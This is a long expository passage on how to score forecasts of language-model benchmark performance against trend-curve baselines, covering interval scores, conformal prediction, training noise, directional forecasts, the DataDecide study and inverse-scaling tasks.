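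A large disagreement can also mean that the curve has failed, as it did when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to two near-zero AIME scores. Almost any cautious guess would beat such a curve, so on these tasks the researcher's forecast should also have to beat a guess that repeats the last small model's score.

### What to fix in advance

A researcher or sceptic who can choose the comparison after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the mechanistic forecast win or lose, as they prefer. Both therefore have to fix the form of the curve, the cut-off between small and large models, the list of models and the list of tasks beforehand.

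In the running example, the choice of functional form alone can move the forecast by 23 points. Ruan and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed which method better predicted subtraction performance. Krajewski and colleagues tried several cut-offs and found their power law generally more robust, though the broken power law sometimes did better. Dropping one inefficient model family can change the slope of a pooled curve.

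Judging forecasts on only part of an El Niño misled people about how well the models had performed. The journal *Science* reported a major success for physical models, based on an analysis that covered only the start of the event. One of those models did beat the statistical baseline by 31% over that period, at a lead of six to eight months, but it forecast the end of the event badly. Knaff and Landsea had frozen their baseline before the El Niño began, so they could not have fitted it to the outcome.

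Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose that researchers register their plans twice, before fitting anything and again before testing. They cite a study of how widely social media posts spread. With the same data and model, accuracy was near 100% for predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but R² was about 35% for predicting how many it would get. They also warn that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

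For a scale split, the first registration would fix the models, the cut-off, the rule for selecting tasks and the rule for choosing a curve, such as taking the one with the smallest error on a set of medium-sized models. The second would contain the mechanistic and baseline forecasts, and would be filed before anyone runs the large model on the tasks. To deal with uneven tuning, someone who expects the baseline to win could build it.

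### When a true hypothesis only matches the trend

A hypothesis that correctly explains why scores rise as they do should make forecasts that follow the trend curve, so requiring it to beat the curve seems to penalise it for being right. Cai and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their scaling law, which predicts scores from hidden skills, was slightly less accurate than a compute curve with a separate starting level for each model family. They defend the law as easier to interpret, but ease of interpretation alone is not evidence that the skills are real.

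A better defence is that a hypothesis can match the curve while using less. Economists measure this with two quantities. *Completeness*, as *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) defines it, is

(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a model fits invented data, and *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes it as a gauge of flexibility. A model that could have fitted almost any data has low restrictiveness, so fitting the real data counts less in its favor. An extra free parameter can only raise completeness and lower restrictiveness, so *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends asking whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of restrictiveness.

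In the running example, repeating the last score misses by 26 points and the direct sigmoid misses by 7. If noise alone makes a miss of 2 points unavoidable, the sigmoid's completeness is 19/24, or 79%. A hypothesis that also misses by 7 has the same completeness. But the sigmoid's steepness was fitted to three small models, and the same method could have fitted a much steeper or shallower rise. If the hypothesis derived the steepness from the structure of the task and needed only one small model to set the level, its forecast had a greater risk of being wrong.

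We can turn that risk into odds. Suppose a hypothesis implies a rise of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that if it is false, any rise from 0 to 20 points is equally likely. The true rise then has a 10% chance of falling within 1 point of the forecast by luck. If that chance is 90% when the hypothesis is true, a forecast that close multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 9, even though a fitted line would have done just as well. Such forecasts are possible in principle, since one recent theory of scaling exponents has no free parameters.

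This defence has limits, partly because a parameter count leaves out the researcher's earlier choices. Someone who considered ten mechanisms and kept the one that implied the right slope has in effect fitted the slope. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) partially checks for this by taking a theory's parameters from earlier literature instead of the data at hand. In predicting how people value gambles, prospect theory kept two thirds of its completeness under this check, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept none.

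Using less data and fewer fitted parameters than the baseline isn't enough to validate a mechanistic forecast, because simply repeating the last score requires only one model and no fitted parameters. And if several mechanisms imply the same slope, a correct forecast supports all of them equally.

A hypothesis that forecasts about as accurately as the curve near the fitted data ought to do better than the curve where those data are less informative. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found something similar for choices between gambles, where economic theories predicted choices in new settings more reliably than two flexible machine-learning methods. If a researcher's forecasts are only as accurate as the curve's at ten times the compute, the researcher should therefore use the hypothesis to forecast a model with a different design or training text, for which the old curve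 may no longer hold.

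## Scoring interval forecasts against a baseline

The simplest scoring rules compare how far each forecast missed. In the running example, the direct sigmoid predicted 64%, and the researcher with a mechanistic hypothesis predicted 60%. If the fourth model scores 58%, the sigmoid missed by 6 points and the researcher by 2, which gives the researcher a skill score of 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. Squaring the errors before dividing would raise the skill score to 0.89, so both sides should agree on the error measure beforehand.

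Skill scores have no lower limit, so one very negative score can distort an average over tasks. Suppose that on another task the baseline misses by only half a point, while the researcher again misses by 2. The skill score for that task is −3, and the average over the two tasks is about −1.2, even though the researcher's errors total 4 points and the baseline's total 6.5. Adding up the errors before dividing gives a skill score of 0.38, which describes the record much better.

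Skill scores can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Dividing by the baseline's error penalizes a miss more heavily when the outcome lands close to the baseline's forecast, so a researcher who wants a high skill score has a reason to shade the forecast towards the baseline. For probability forecasts scored by the Brier rule, the gain from this kind of shading becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate, but comparisons across model scale rarely have many. It is safer to pick the winner by the difference in average error and use the skill score only to describe the size of the lead.

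### Coverage and width

A point forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Suppose the baseline and the researcher also give 90% intervals, 40% to 75% for the baseline and 55% to 65% for the researcher. A score of 58% falls inside both, but the researcher, with the narrower interval, took a much bigger risk of being wrong.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and 90% intervals should cover about 90% of outcomes. Coverage is necessary but easy to fake. A forecaster who gives "0 to 100%" on nine tasks out of ten and "exactly 3%" on the tenth will achieve 90% coverage with uninformative forecasts. Rewarding narrow intervals without checking coverage would be just as bad, because a forecaster could then get the best score by always giving a single point.

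The *interval score* charges for both. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower interval scores are better here, as in most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point of width adds 1 to the score and each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20.

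If the model scores 58%, the baseline's penalty is 35 and the researcher's is 10, both entirely for width. If the model scores 70%, the baseline's penalty is still 35, but the researcher's rises to 110, with 10 for width and 20 × 5 for missing by 5 points. The researcher's interval beats the baseline's for any outcome between 53.75% and 66.25%, so it can still win if it misses by less than 1.25 points.

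The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. For a 90% interval, where this factor is 20, raising the top by one point always adds 1 to the penalty but removes 20 if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 1 in 20. The researcher should stop where that chance is exactly 5% and, by the same reasoning, leave 5% below the bottom, which makes an honest 90% interval.

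An interval forecast can get a low interval score even if its stated coverage is inaccurate. Suppose the baseline's interval always contains the outcome, and the researcher's narrower interval misses by 5 points whenever it fails. Relative to the baseline, the researcher gains 25 each time the narrower interval contains the outcome and loses 75 each time it doesn't, so the researcher wins on average if it contains the outcome more than three times in four. Intervals labeled 90% that achieve only 80% coverage would still win. Anyone reporting interval scores should report coverage next to them.

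### Pinball loss and several intervals at once

The ends of a 90% interval are forecasts of two quantiles, the 5th and 95th percentiles. *Pinball loss* scores one quantile at a time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y,

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At the 95th percentile, the penalty per point is 19 times as large for an outcome above the forecast as for one below it. With an outcome of 58%, the baseline's 95th percentile forecast of 75% has a penalty of 0.05 × 17 = 0.85, and its 5th percentile forecast of 40% has a penalty of 0.05 × 18 = 0.90. The sum is 1.75, and dividing it by α/2 = 0.05 gives the interval score of 35.

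A single interval treats every outcome inside it alike. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a finer rule, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted for forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States. Forecasters gave a median and eleven intervals of different widths, and the *weighted interval score* averages the penalties. With a median m and K intervals it is

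(½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ) / (K + ½)

The result is in the same units as an ordinary error. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, it equals the absolute error, so we can use it to compare a point forecast with a full set of intervals. The table applies both rules to the running example, with one 90% interval each.

| Forecast | Interval score at 58% | Interval score at 70% | Weighted score at 58% | Weighted score at 70% |
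|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 64%, interval 40–75% | 35 | 35 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Researcher: 60%, interval 55–65% | 10 | 110 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Researcher: exactly 60% | 40 | 200 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Admitting some uncertainty improves the researcher's score even when the forecast is good.

When two forecasters have the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals can still have the worse interval score. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* states the opposite as a rule, but a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery provides a counterexample. They generated a series whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and compared 100,000 forecasts from each of several methods. Intervals from the true distribution at each step covered 95.0% of outcomes, with an average width of 4.00. A method that minimised average width also covered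 95.0%, with an average width of 3.79. But its average penalty was worse, 10.64 against 9.55, because it gave its narrowest intervals when the outcome was most uncertain and then missed by a lot. Across model scale, the equivalent mistake would be to give narrow intervals for tasks where abrupt jumps are likely.

To connect a score to the odds of a hypothesis, researchers need the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery note that the difference between two such scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio by which a result multiplies the odds. If both forecasts in the example are bell curves centred on their intervals, a result of 58% multiplies the odds in the researcher's favour by 2.8, and a result of 70% divides them by 32.

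The logarithmic score's severity can be a drawback. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 influenza models and found two that did well on interval-based scores but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because their forecasts were centred accurately but too narrow. A forecast that gives zero probability to the actual outcome gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The influenza competition avoided this by capping the penalty, which made the rule improper. Interval scores suit comparisons in which a few large misses shouldn't determine the result. But a confident miss should count heavily when we are judging how far to believe a mechanism, which favours the logarithmic score.

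### Honest intervals for a trend line

The comparison is fair only if the baseline's interval is a serious attempt at a forecast. An interval that is far too wide is easy to beat, and so is one that is far too narrow, because it is penalized heavily when the result falls outside it. A fitted curve gives only a single value at each level of compute, so the person building the baseline has to estimate how wrong that value might be.

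A common method is the *bootstrap*. The forecaster draws a new sample from the small models' results, with repeats allowed, refits the curve, and does this hundreds of times. The spread of the resulting forecasts shows how much the curve depends on which models were in the sample. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use this spread to describe their own fits but explain why it is too narrow for predicting a new model's result. The spread leaves out the scatter of individual results around the curve and any systematic error from choosing the wrong formula. It also shrinks as small models are added, even if the formula is wrong.

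A straight line shows the size of the first omission. If individual scores scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the uncertainty of the line itself at a point x is

s × √(1/n + (x − mean x)² / Σ(xᵢ − mean x)²)

where n is the number of small models. The uncertainty of a new score has an extra 1 under the root. With the three models of the running example, these come to 2.2s and 2.4s at 10²⁴ operations, so ignoring the scatter does little harm. With ten models at each of the three levels of compute they are 0.7s and 1.2s, and an interval based on the line's uncertainty would be little more than half as wide as it should be. Neither calculation covers the chance that the line is the wrong curve, and in the running example the sigmoid's forecast is 13 points higher.

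Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that an error in a power law's exponent produces a larger forecast error with every tenfold increase in scale beyond the small models. The widening band they draw to illustrate this assumes that the power law is right and that the forecaster knows the irreducible loss. In practice the forecaster usually has to estimate the irreducible loss too, which adds uncertainty.

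Bryant and Liu's solution is *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of the interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. They apply it to training loss as follows:

1. Sort the small models by compute and fit the curve to the lowest 40%.
2. Forecast every model above that cut and record the errors.
3. Raise the cut by 5% and repeat, until it passes 85%.
4. Find the limits that leave 5% of the recorded errors on each side, and apply them to the forecast for the large model.

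They measure errors as differences in the logarithm of the loss, so the limits become percentages. Suppose the limits are a forecast 2% too low and a forecast 5% too high, and the curve forecasts a loss of 2.04, as in the two-step version of the running example. The 90% interval then runs from about 1.94 to 2.08. Putting those losses through the second curve gives scores of roughly 43% to 52%. That range leaves out errors in the second curve, so a forecaster who wants an interval for the score should record errors in the score itself.

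The method assumes that the new error comes from the same pool as the recorded ones, so the practice forecasts must run from less compute to more. Holding out models at random would mostly test the curve between points used to fit it, which gives errors that are too small. On a set of 400 language models, Bryant and Liu found that the standard formula for loss had a typical error of 0.9% on the models used to fit it, but 2.2% on held-out models with the most compute.

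Even practice forecasts made in the right direction may span a smaller increase in compute than the real forecast. The three small models in the running example span a factor of 100 in compute, and the forecast extends another factor of 100. If a developer filled that span evenly with dozens of models, a cut at 40% would allow practice forecasts over at most 16 times the compute. The interval would describe errors only up to that distance, so someone would have to widen it by judgement. The method also needs at least 19 recorded errors to give a 90% interval, because with fewer the interval would require an error larger than any recorded. Forecasts made from successive cuts reuse the same models, so 19 errors aren't 19 independent tests.

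Bryant and Liu also forecast the losses of seven large language models with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest in the set. Their formula gave narrow intervals and forecasts close to the truth, while the standard formula forecast losses that were too high, with wider intervals. Their formula is a sensible baseline for short distances, but seven results can't establish 90% coverage. Perfectly calibrated and independent 90% intervals would miss at least one result in about half of such tests.

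### Intervals from assumptions about curves

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a range of plausible curves and narrows it using the data, so it can produce an interval from only a few points. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) expressed their assumptions as 1.6 million artificial curves. Some fell smoothly, some fell in several stages, and some fell, rose and fell again. They trained a transformer to predict a probability distribution for the rest of each curve from its start. Given the start of a real curve, the transformer produces a forecast and an interval in one step.

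Lee and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on curves of error against the amount of training data. On curves that fall, rise and fall again, its average log-likelihood (the logarithmic score for continuous quantities) was 2.6, compared with 1.3 for a Bayesian version of the broken power law and −10.6 for a Bayesian version of the simple power law. The simple power law cannot bend upwards, so it gave almost no probability to the observed errors. On smooth curves for machine translation, however, the transformer was less accurate than some simpler formulas. Lee and colleagues suspect that allowing for complicated shapes made it less accurate there.

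If an artificial curve was falling where its visible part ended, Lee and colleagues never let it change course later. They considered such changes impossible to foresee and thought that allowing for them would make the intervals uselessly wide. This matters for emergent capabilities, because the transformer's intervals are reliable only if nothing surprising happens beyond the small models. When the visible part of a curve fell steadily and the hidden part turned upwards, the forecast failed.

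The latent-variable framework of Cai and colleagues deals with another kind of uncertainty, about how good a new model family is. To build an interval for a model that nobody has tested, it repeats three random draws:

- a set of values for the formula's parameters, from the range that the data allow
- a level of hidden ability for the family, consistent with the scores of its members so far
- a score for the new model, given the first two draws

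For a 95% interval, the forecaster takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting scores. The last draw adds the scatter that a bootstrap of the curve leaves out. It comes from a beta distribution, which keeps scores between 0 and 100%. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where μ is the expected score and φ is fitted for each test. If μ is 60% and φ is 99, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points.

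Cai and colleagues give the example of using the scores of Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to set an interval for another member of the family. Their data contain 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so the framework has to rely heavily on data from other families. It uses one slope for all families, so the interval does not allow for a family that improves faster or slower with scale. Conformal errors would reveal this problem if the family had enough smaller members.

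### Upper limits for a given amount of compute

Quantile forecasts can also estimate how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the 98th percentile of scores among models with the same initial training compute, including models that developers trained further. It fits a sigmoid for each of six benchmarks by minimising a smoothed pinball loss. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves put this percentile at 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

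They fitted the curves to models from one period and checked whether 98% of the next period's models fell below them. The average error in coverage was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Small differences in coverage matter here because only 2% of models should exceed the curve. A shortfall of 2.2 points would mean that 4.2% did, more than twice as many.

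Pinball loss gives a clearer comparison. On the later models it was 0.00493 for the sigmoid and 0.00623 for the constant, which gives the sigmoid a skill score of 0.21. A step function, with a separate constant for each range of compute, had a loss of 0.00500. Knowing a model's compute therefore improved the forecasts, but the sigmoid's S-shape added almost no improvement over the step function.

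Zhang and colleagues tested the later models only where their compute overlapped with that of the earlier ones, to avoid extrapolating. Within that range, the curves stayed accurate over time, with coverage errors within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks. On mathematics, the limit kept rising, and too many new models exceeded the old curve. The test doesn't show how the curves would do at a larger scale, where a step function couldn't give a useful prediction. A researcher can still use such a curve to check a mechanistic forecast, because predicting a score above it means predicting that a model will beat nearly everything built with similar compute.

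### Noise in the result

Part of every miss is due to chance, because two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different scores if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters and ten that differed only in data order. The tasks on which these models' scores varied more were also those on which scores varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. A forecaster can therefore estimate the noise from one run. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of a model this size spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

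Heineman and colleagues then forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks with a two-step fit. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the model's scores were noisier across its last checkpoints (correlation 0.65). They suggest that this noise limits how accurate a forecast can be, and that an error smaller than the noise is due to luck.

If training noise adds an independent standard deviation of 1 point to the 2.2-point standard error of a 500-question test, the total standard deviation is 2.4 points. Someone who knew the model's expected score exactly would still need a 90% interval 8 points wide, and would miss by 1.9 points on average. The researcher's interval of 10 points is therefore very ambitious. A baseline that missed by 2 points on average would leave almost no room for a forecaster to do better on such a test. Krajewski and colleagues' power law was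 that accurate over short distances, although the noise in their tests may have been smaller.

Using more questions or averaging over checkpoints would reduce the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging consistently improved predictions of large models from small ones. Both sides would have to agree in advance to forecast the average.

### Five intervals out of five

Suppose a researcher gives 90% intervals for five tasks and all five hold. This would happen 59% of the time if the true coverage was 90%, but also 33% of the time if it was only 80%, so it is weak evidence that the coverage is 90%. Over 50 independent tasks, about 45 intervals would hold at 90% coverage, give or take 2, and about 40 would hold at 80% coverage, give or take 3. Even then, the two coverage rates would sometimes be hard to tell apart.

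Tasks scored on the same model are not independent. If the large model trains unusually well, it will beat expectations on most of them at once. Suppose the errors on 20 tasks have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The effective number of independent tasks, for estimating the average error, is

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

A researcher who forecast higher scores than the baseline on all 20 tasks could win every comparison because of one lucky training run. The framework of Cai and colleagues does not account for this, because it treats scores as independent given the family's ability and each model's size and training data. If one model outperforms the rest of its family on every task, the framework treats each result as a separate coincidence.

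Statisticians often use the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether one forecaster's average score is really better than another's. Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many related quantities. They also warn that scores at long distances vary more and can dominate an average, so it makes sense to report results at ten times the compute separately from those at a hundred times.

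A cautious alternative is to average the difference in interval scores over all tasks for each held-out model, then count the models on which the mechanistic forecasts win. If neither forecaster is better, the chance that the mechanistic forecasts win on all of eight independent models is 1 in 256. The models should come from different families where possible, since eight sizes of one family share a training recipe and may all depart from the trend for the same reason.

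## Scoring forecasts of direction

A *directional forecast* covers only whether a quantity will rise or fall, or which of two models will score higher. Many mechanistic hypotheses imply nothing more exact. For example, a researcher who finds that larger models are better at copying text may not know how many points this adds on a given test. But directional forecasts are easy to get right, because most scores rise with scale. The baseline for them is therefore *bigger is better*, the rule that the larger model will do better on every task.

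### Eight out of ten

Suppose the rule is right on 80% of tasks. (The real figure depends on the tasks and on how much the models differ in compute. Many tasks scale irregularly, but a noisy or abrupt rise is still a rise.) On ten independent tasks, the rule gets at least eight right with probability

0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 ≈ 0.68,

where the three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten. A researcher who reports eight correct forecasts out of ten has therefore done nothing that the rule wouldn't do two times in three. Even a perfect ten has an 11% chance. The chance of a perfect record falls below 5% only at 14 cases, since 0.8¹³ is 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%. Against a coin flip, five would be enough.

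Forecasts of a fall are much more informative. Someone who forecast a fall on randomly chosen tasks would be right 20% of the time, so they would have a 4% chance of getting two out of two right, which is about as unlikely as the rule's 14 in a row. They would have a 2.7% chance of getting at least three out of four right.

Counting correct answers can hide this kind of skill. Suppose scores fall on 4 of 20 tasks, and a researcher forecasts a fall on 6 tasks, 3 of them correctly, and a rise on the other 14. The researcher gets 16 forecasts right, the same number as the rule. Forecasts of a fall improve the count only if more than half of them are right, although any success rate above the 20% base rate shows some knowledge.

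Scoring probabilities shows whether a forecaster can tell which tasks are risky. A forecaster who gives every task an 80% chance of rising gets a Brier score of 0.16. A researcher who gives the risky tasks 50% and the others 93% gets a better score, 0.12. Directional forecasts should therefore include probabilities, and the baseline should state the base rate instead of predicting "up" for every task.

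### Meehl's two urns

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that correctly predicting the direction of an effect gives a theory very little support, and even less as experiments improve.

Meehl starts from the premise that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, 91% of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship. A large enough study will therefore nearly always find a difference in one direction or the other.

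Meehl then imagines one urn full of theories and another full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random, so the two are unrelated, and arbitrarily takes the theory to predict that the first group will score higher. This prediction will be right half the time, but a crude experiment would miss some of the differences, so the worthless theory would pass fewer than half its tests. As measurement improves, its pass rate rises towards one half. Meehl compares this to a theory of weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April, in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

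In physics, better measurement has the opposite effect, because a theory usually predicts a number or the form of a curve, and greater precision narrows the range of results that agree with it. Meehl (1990) calls a theory strong if it predicts numbers and weak if it predicts only a direction.

Both effects are easy to reproduce with language models. Suppose that, on an unlimited supply of questions, one model would score 60% and the next larger model 65%. A worthless theory implies that the score will rise. If the two scores are treated as independent, the rise will be statistically significant at the 5% level about half the time on a test of 500 questions and almost always on a test of 5,000. Another worthless theory implies that the larger model will score exactly 68%. A 5% significance test will fail to reject that forecast about 70% of the time with 500 questions, but less than 1% of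 the time with 5,000.

A worthless theory can get the direction right more often in forecasts across model scale than in Meehl's urns. Meehl treats one half as the lower limit on such a theory's success rate when measurement is perfect, but in the example above, a worthless theory that always implies improvement would be right 80% of the time.

*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses how psychologists should respond to this. Its author doubts that they can build theories as exact as those in physics, and would rather they kept improving imperfect models than rejected hypotheses nobody believed. A commenter on the post objects that a directional test can still be demanding if the opposite result was a real possibility beforehand. That condition holds for forecasts of a fall and for comparisons between two models of the same size,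 where "bigger is better" does not apply.

### Which training data will win

Developers make same-size comparisons whenever they choose training data. They train small models on several candidate datasets, or *data recipes*, to predict which would produce the best large model. *DataDecide* is the most thorough public test of such forecasts. The researchers, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained 1,050 models, using 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. At the largest size, the researchers ran all three seeds to completion and used the average result to determine which recipe was actually better.

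They measured success by *decision accuracy*, the share of recipe pairs that a method puts in the right order:

decision accuracy = (pairs whose predicted winner is the actual winner) / (all pairs)

With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, and guessing gets about half of them right. As Heineman and colleagues point out, decision accuracy is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. The 300 pairs provide far fewer than 300 independent tests, because each recipe appears in 24 of them.

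The simplest method is to train every recipe at one small size and assume that the order will stay the same at the large size. At 150 million parameters, this gave the right order for about 80% of pairs of recipes, ranked by their average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Each of those small models takes about 2% of the compute of a large one.

The researchers then tried eight versions of a scaling law. They fitted curves to each recipe's results at three or more model sizes, extended the curves to 1 billion parameters and picked the recipe with the higher forecast. None of the eight led to better decisions than the single-size ranking did with the same compute.

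The curves' forecast errors explain only part of this. When fitted to every smaller size, five of the eight versions missed the large models' scores by only about 3 points on average, while the other three missed by 17 to 65 points. But even an error of 3 points can reverse the order of two recipes with similar scores. If their true scores differ by 2 points and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, the forecasts put them in the right order only 68% of the time. The small models' scores would be very poor forecasts of the large models' scores, but they can still put the recipes in the right order, because the order depends only on the differences between scores.

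A ranking at one size can never predict that one recipe will overtake another. A researcher who understood why a recipe stops helping at larger sizes could predict such a change and beat the ranking. It is uncertain how much better such forecasts could do. The 80% success rate suggests that few recipes change places, but the plotted trends cross often, and the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes, so some of the 20% of predictions that were wrong reflect noise that no hypothesis could forecast.

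Accuracy also varied a lot between tests. Small models predicted the order on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. On BoolQ, no small model predicted the order much better than chance. On two programming tests, the small models' scores did not help predict the order, but using the probability they gave to the correct answers instead raised decision accuracy to about 80%. The same change did not improve accuracy on two mathematics tests.

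Later work has raised this baseline. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ran small models on solutions written by experts and measured how well they predicted each token, for example how often the expert's next token was among their top five predictions. On the 25 *DataDecide* recipes, the best of these measures matched the decision accuracy of ordinary test scores with roughly 10,000 times less compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimated each question's difficulty separately from each model's ability, and so needed only 50 questions per benchmark to make decisions at least as accurate as those from traditional scaling laws.

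Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that minor changes to the training settings of small experiments can reverse which data recipe looks better, because each recipe has its own best settings. *DataDecide* used the same settings for every recipe at a given model size. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each recipe before comparing them, so a mechanistic forecast about data should specify whether it refers to models tuned this way.

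### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Mechanistic forecasts are most likely to beat a trend curve where scores reverse direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, produced the largest early collection of falling scores (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Contestants submitted a task with a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored on it. The organisers then ran the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the decline wasn't peculiar to GPT-3. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave prizes to 11, all in the lowest prize category. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

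McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four suspected causes:

- *Strong prior*: memorised text overrides the instructions. Asked for a quote that ends in "heavy", a larger model is more likely to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder".
- *Unwanted imitation*: the model copies errors that are common in human writing, such as faulty logic.
- *Distractor task*: the question resembles an easier one, and the model answers the easier one.
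- *Spurious few-shot*: the examples in the prompt are correct but suggest a misleading pattern.

The distractor-task hypothesis gives the clearest prediction for larger models. One of the winning tasks, NeQA, takes multiple-choice questions and inserts the word "not". A typical question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and answers at random. A larger one can identify beagles as dogs but fails to process the negation, so it confidently answers "dog" and falls below chance. A still larger model might process the "not" and answer "pigeon". The score would then fall and rise again with scale, which researchers call *U-shaped scaling*.

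A small calculation shows what the hypothesis implies. Let q be the share of questions for which the model knows the underlying fact, and n the chance that it takes account of the negation when it does. If it guesses between two options on the rest, then

score = q·n + (1 − q)/2 = ½ + q·(n − ½)

While n is below one half, learning more facts lowers the score. Suppose q rises from 20% to 60% to 90% over three model sizes, while n stays at 10% for the first two and then jumps to 80%. The scores are 42%, 26% and 77%, but a line through the first two scores would forecast a further fall. A researcher could instead estimate q from the original questions and n from negated questions about very easy facts, extrapolate both, and combine them to forecast the score. This method also uses trend curves, but only the hypothesis justifies combining them this way.

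### Which came first, the hypothesis or the curve?

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Wei and colleagues classified six tasks as U-shaped, four as still getting worse with scale and one as improving throughout. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on five of the tasks.

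| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA (negated questions) | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap (altered quotes) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Sig Figs (rounding to significant figures) | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Hindsight Neglect (judging bets by their odds) | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Redefine (symbols with new meanings) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

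The first four are classified as U-shaped, but performance fully recovers only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On NeQA, the largest model still scored below chance and below the smallest model.

These tasks won prizes because larger models did worse on them, but a forecaster who assumed that bigger is better would have predicted the last step well, from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Performance improved clearly on eight of the 11 tasks, changed by less than a point on two and fell only on Redefine. A forecaster who extended the overall change from 1 to 62 billion parameters would have predicted a decline on ten tasks and been clearly wrong on seven of them. A directional trend baseline should therefore include both rules, assuming improvement and extending the earlier trend, and the forecaster has to choose between them in advance.

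The distractor-task hypothesis gets little credit for these results because researchers used it to explain the upturn only after seeing the curves. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it experimentally. They also corrected their count of U-shaped tasks after finding that they had swapped two results. McKenzie and colleagues describe a possible third stage, in which models learn to do the real task, but they did so after seeing the PaLM results. As stated, the hypothesis also doesn't include the model scale at which the third stage should begin. Without estimates of q and n, its defenders can explain any continued fall in score by saying that the models are still too small.

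The declines are closer to being forecasts. Contestants chose their tasks after seeing GPT-3 results, but they could not see the private models, and for most of the winning tasks the decline appeared in the majority of model series. However, the organisers chose the 11 winners from 99 submissions after seeing those results, so the winners can't show how often a contestant's forecast of a decline came true.

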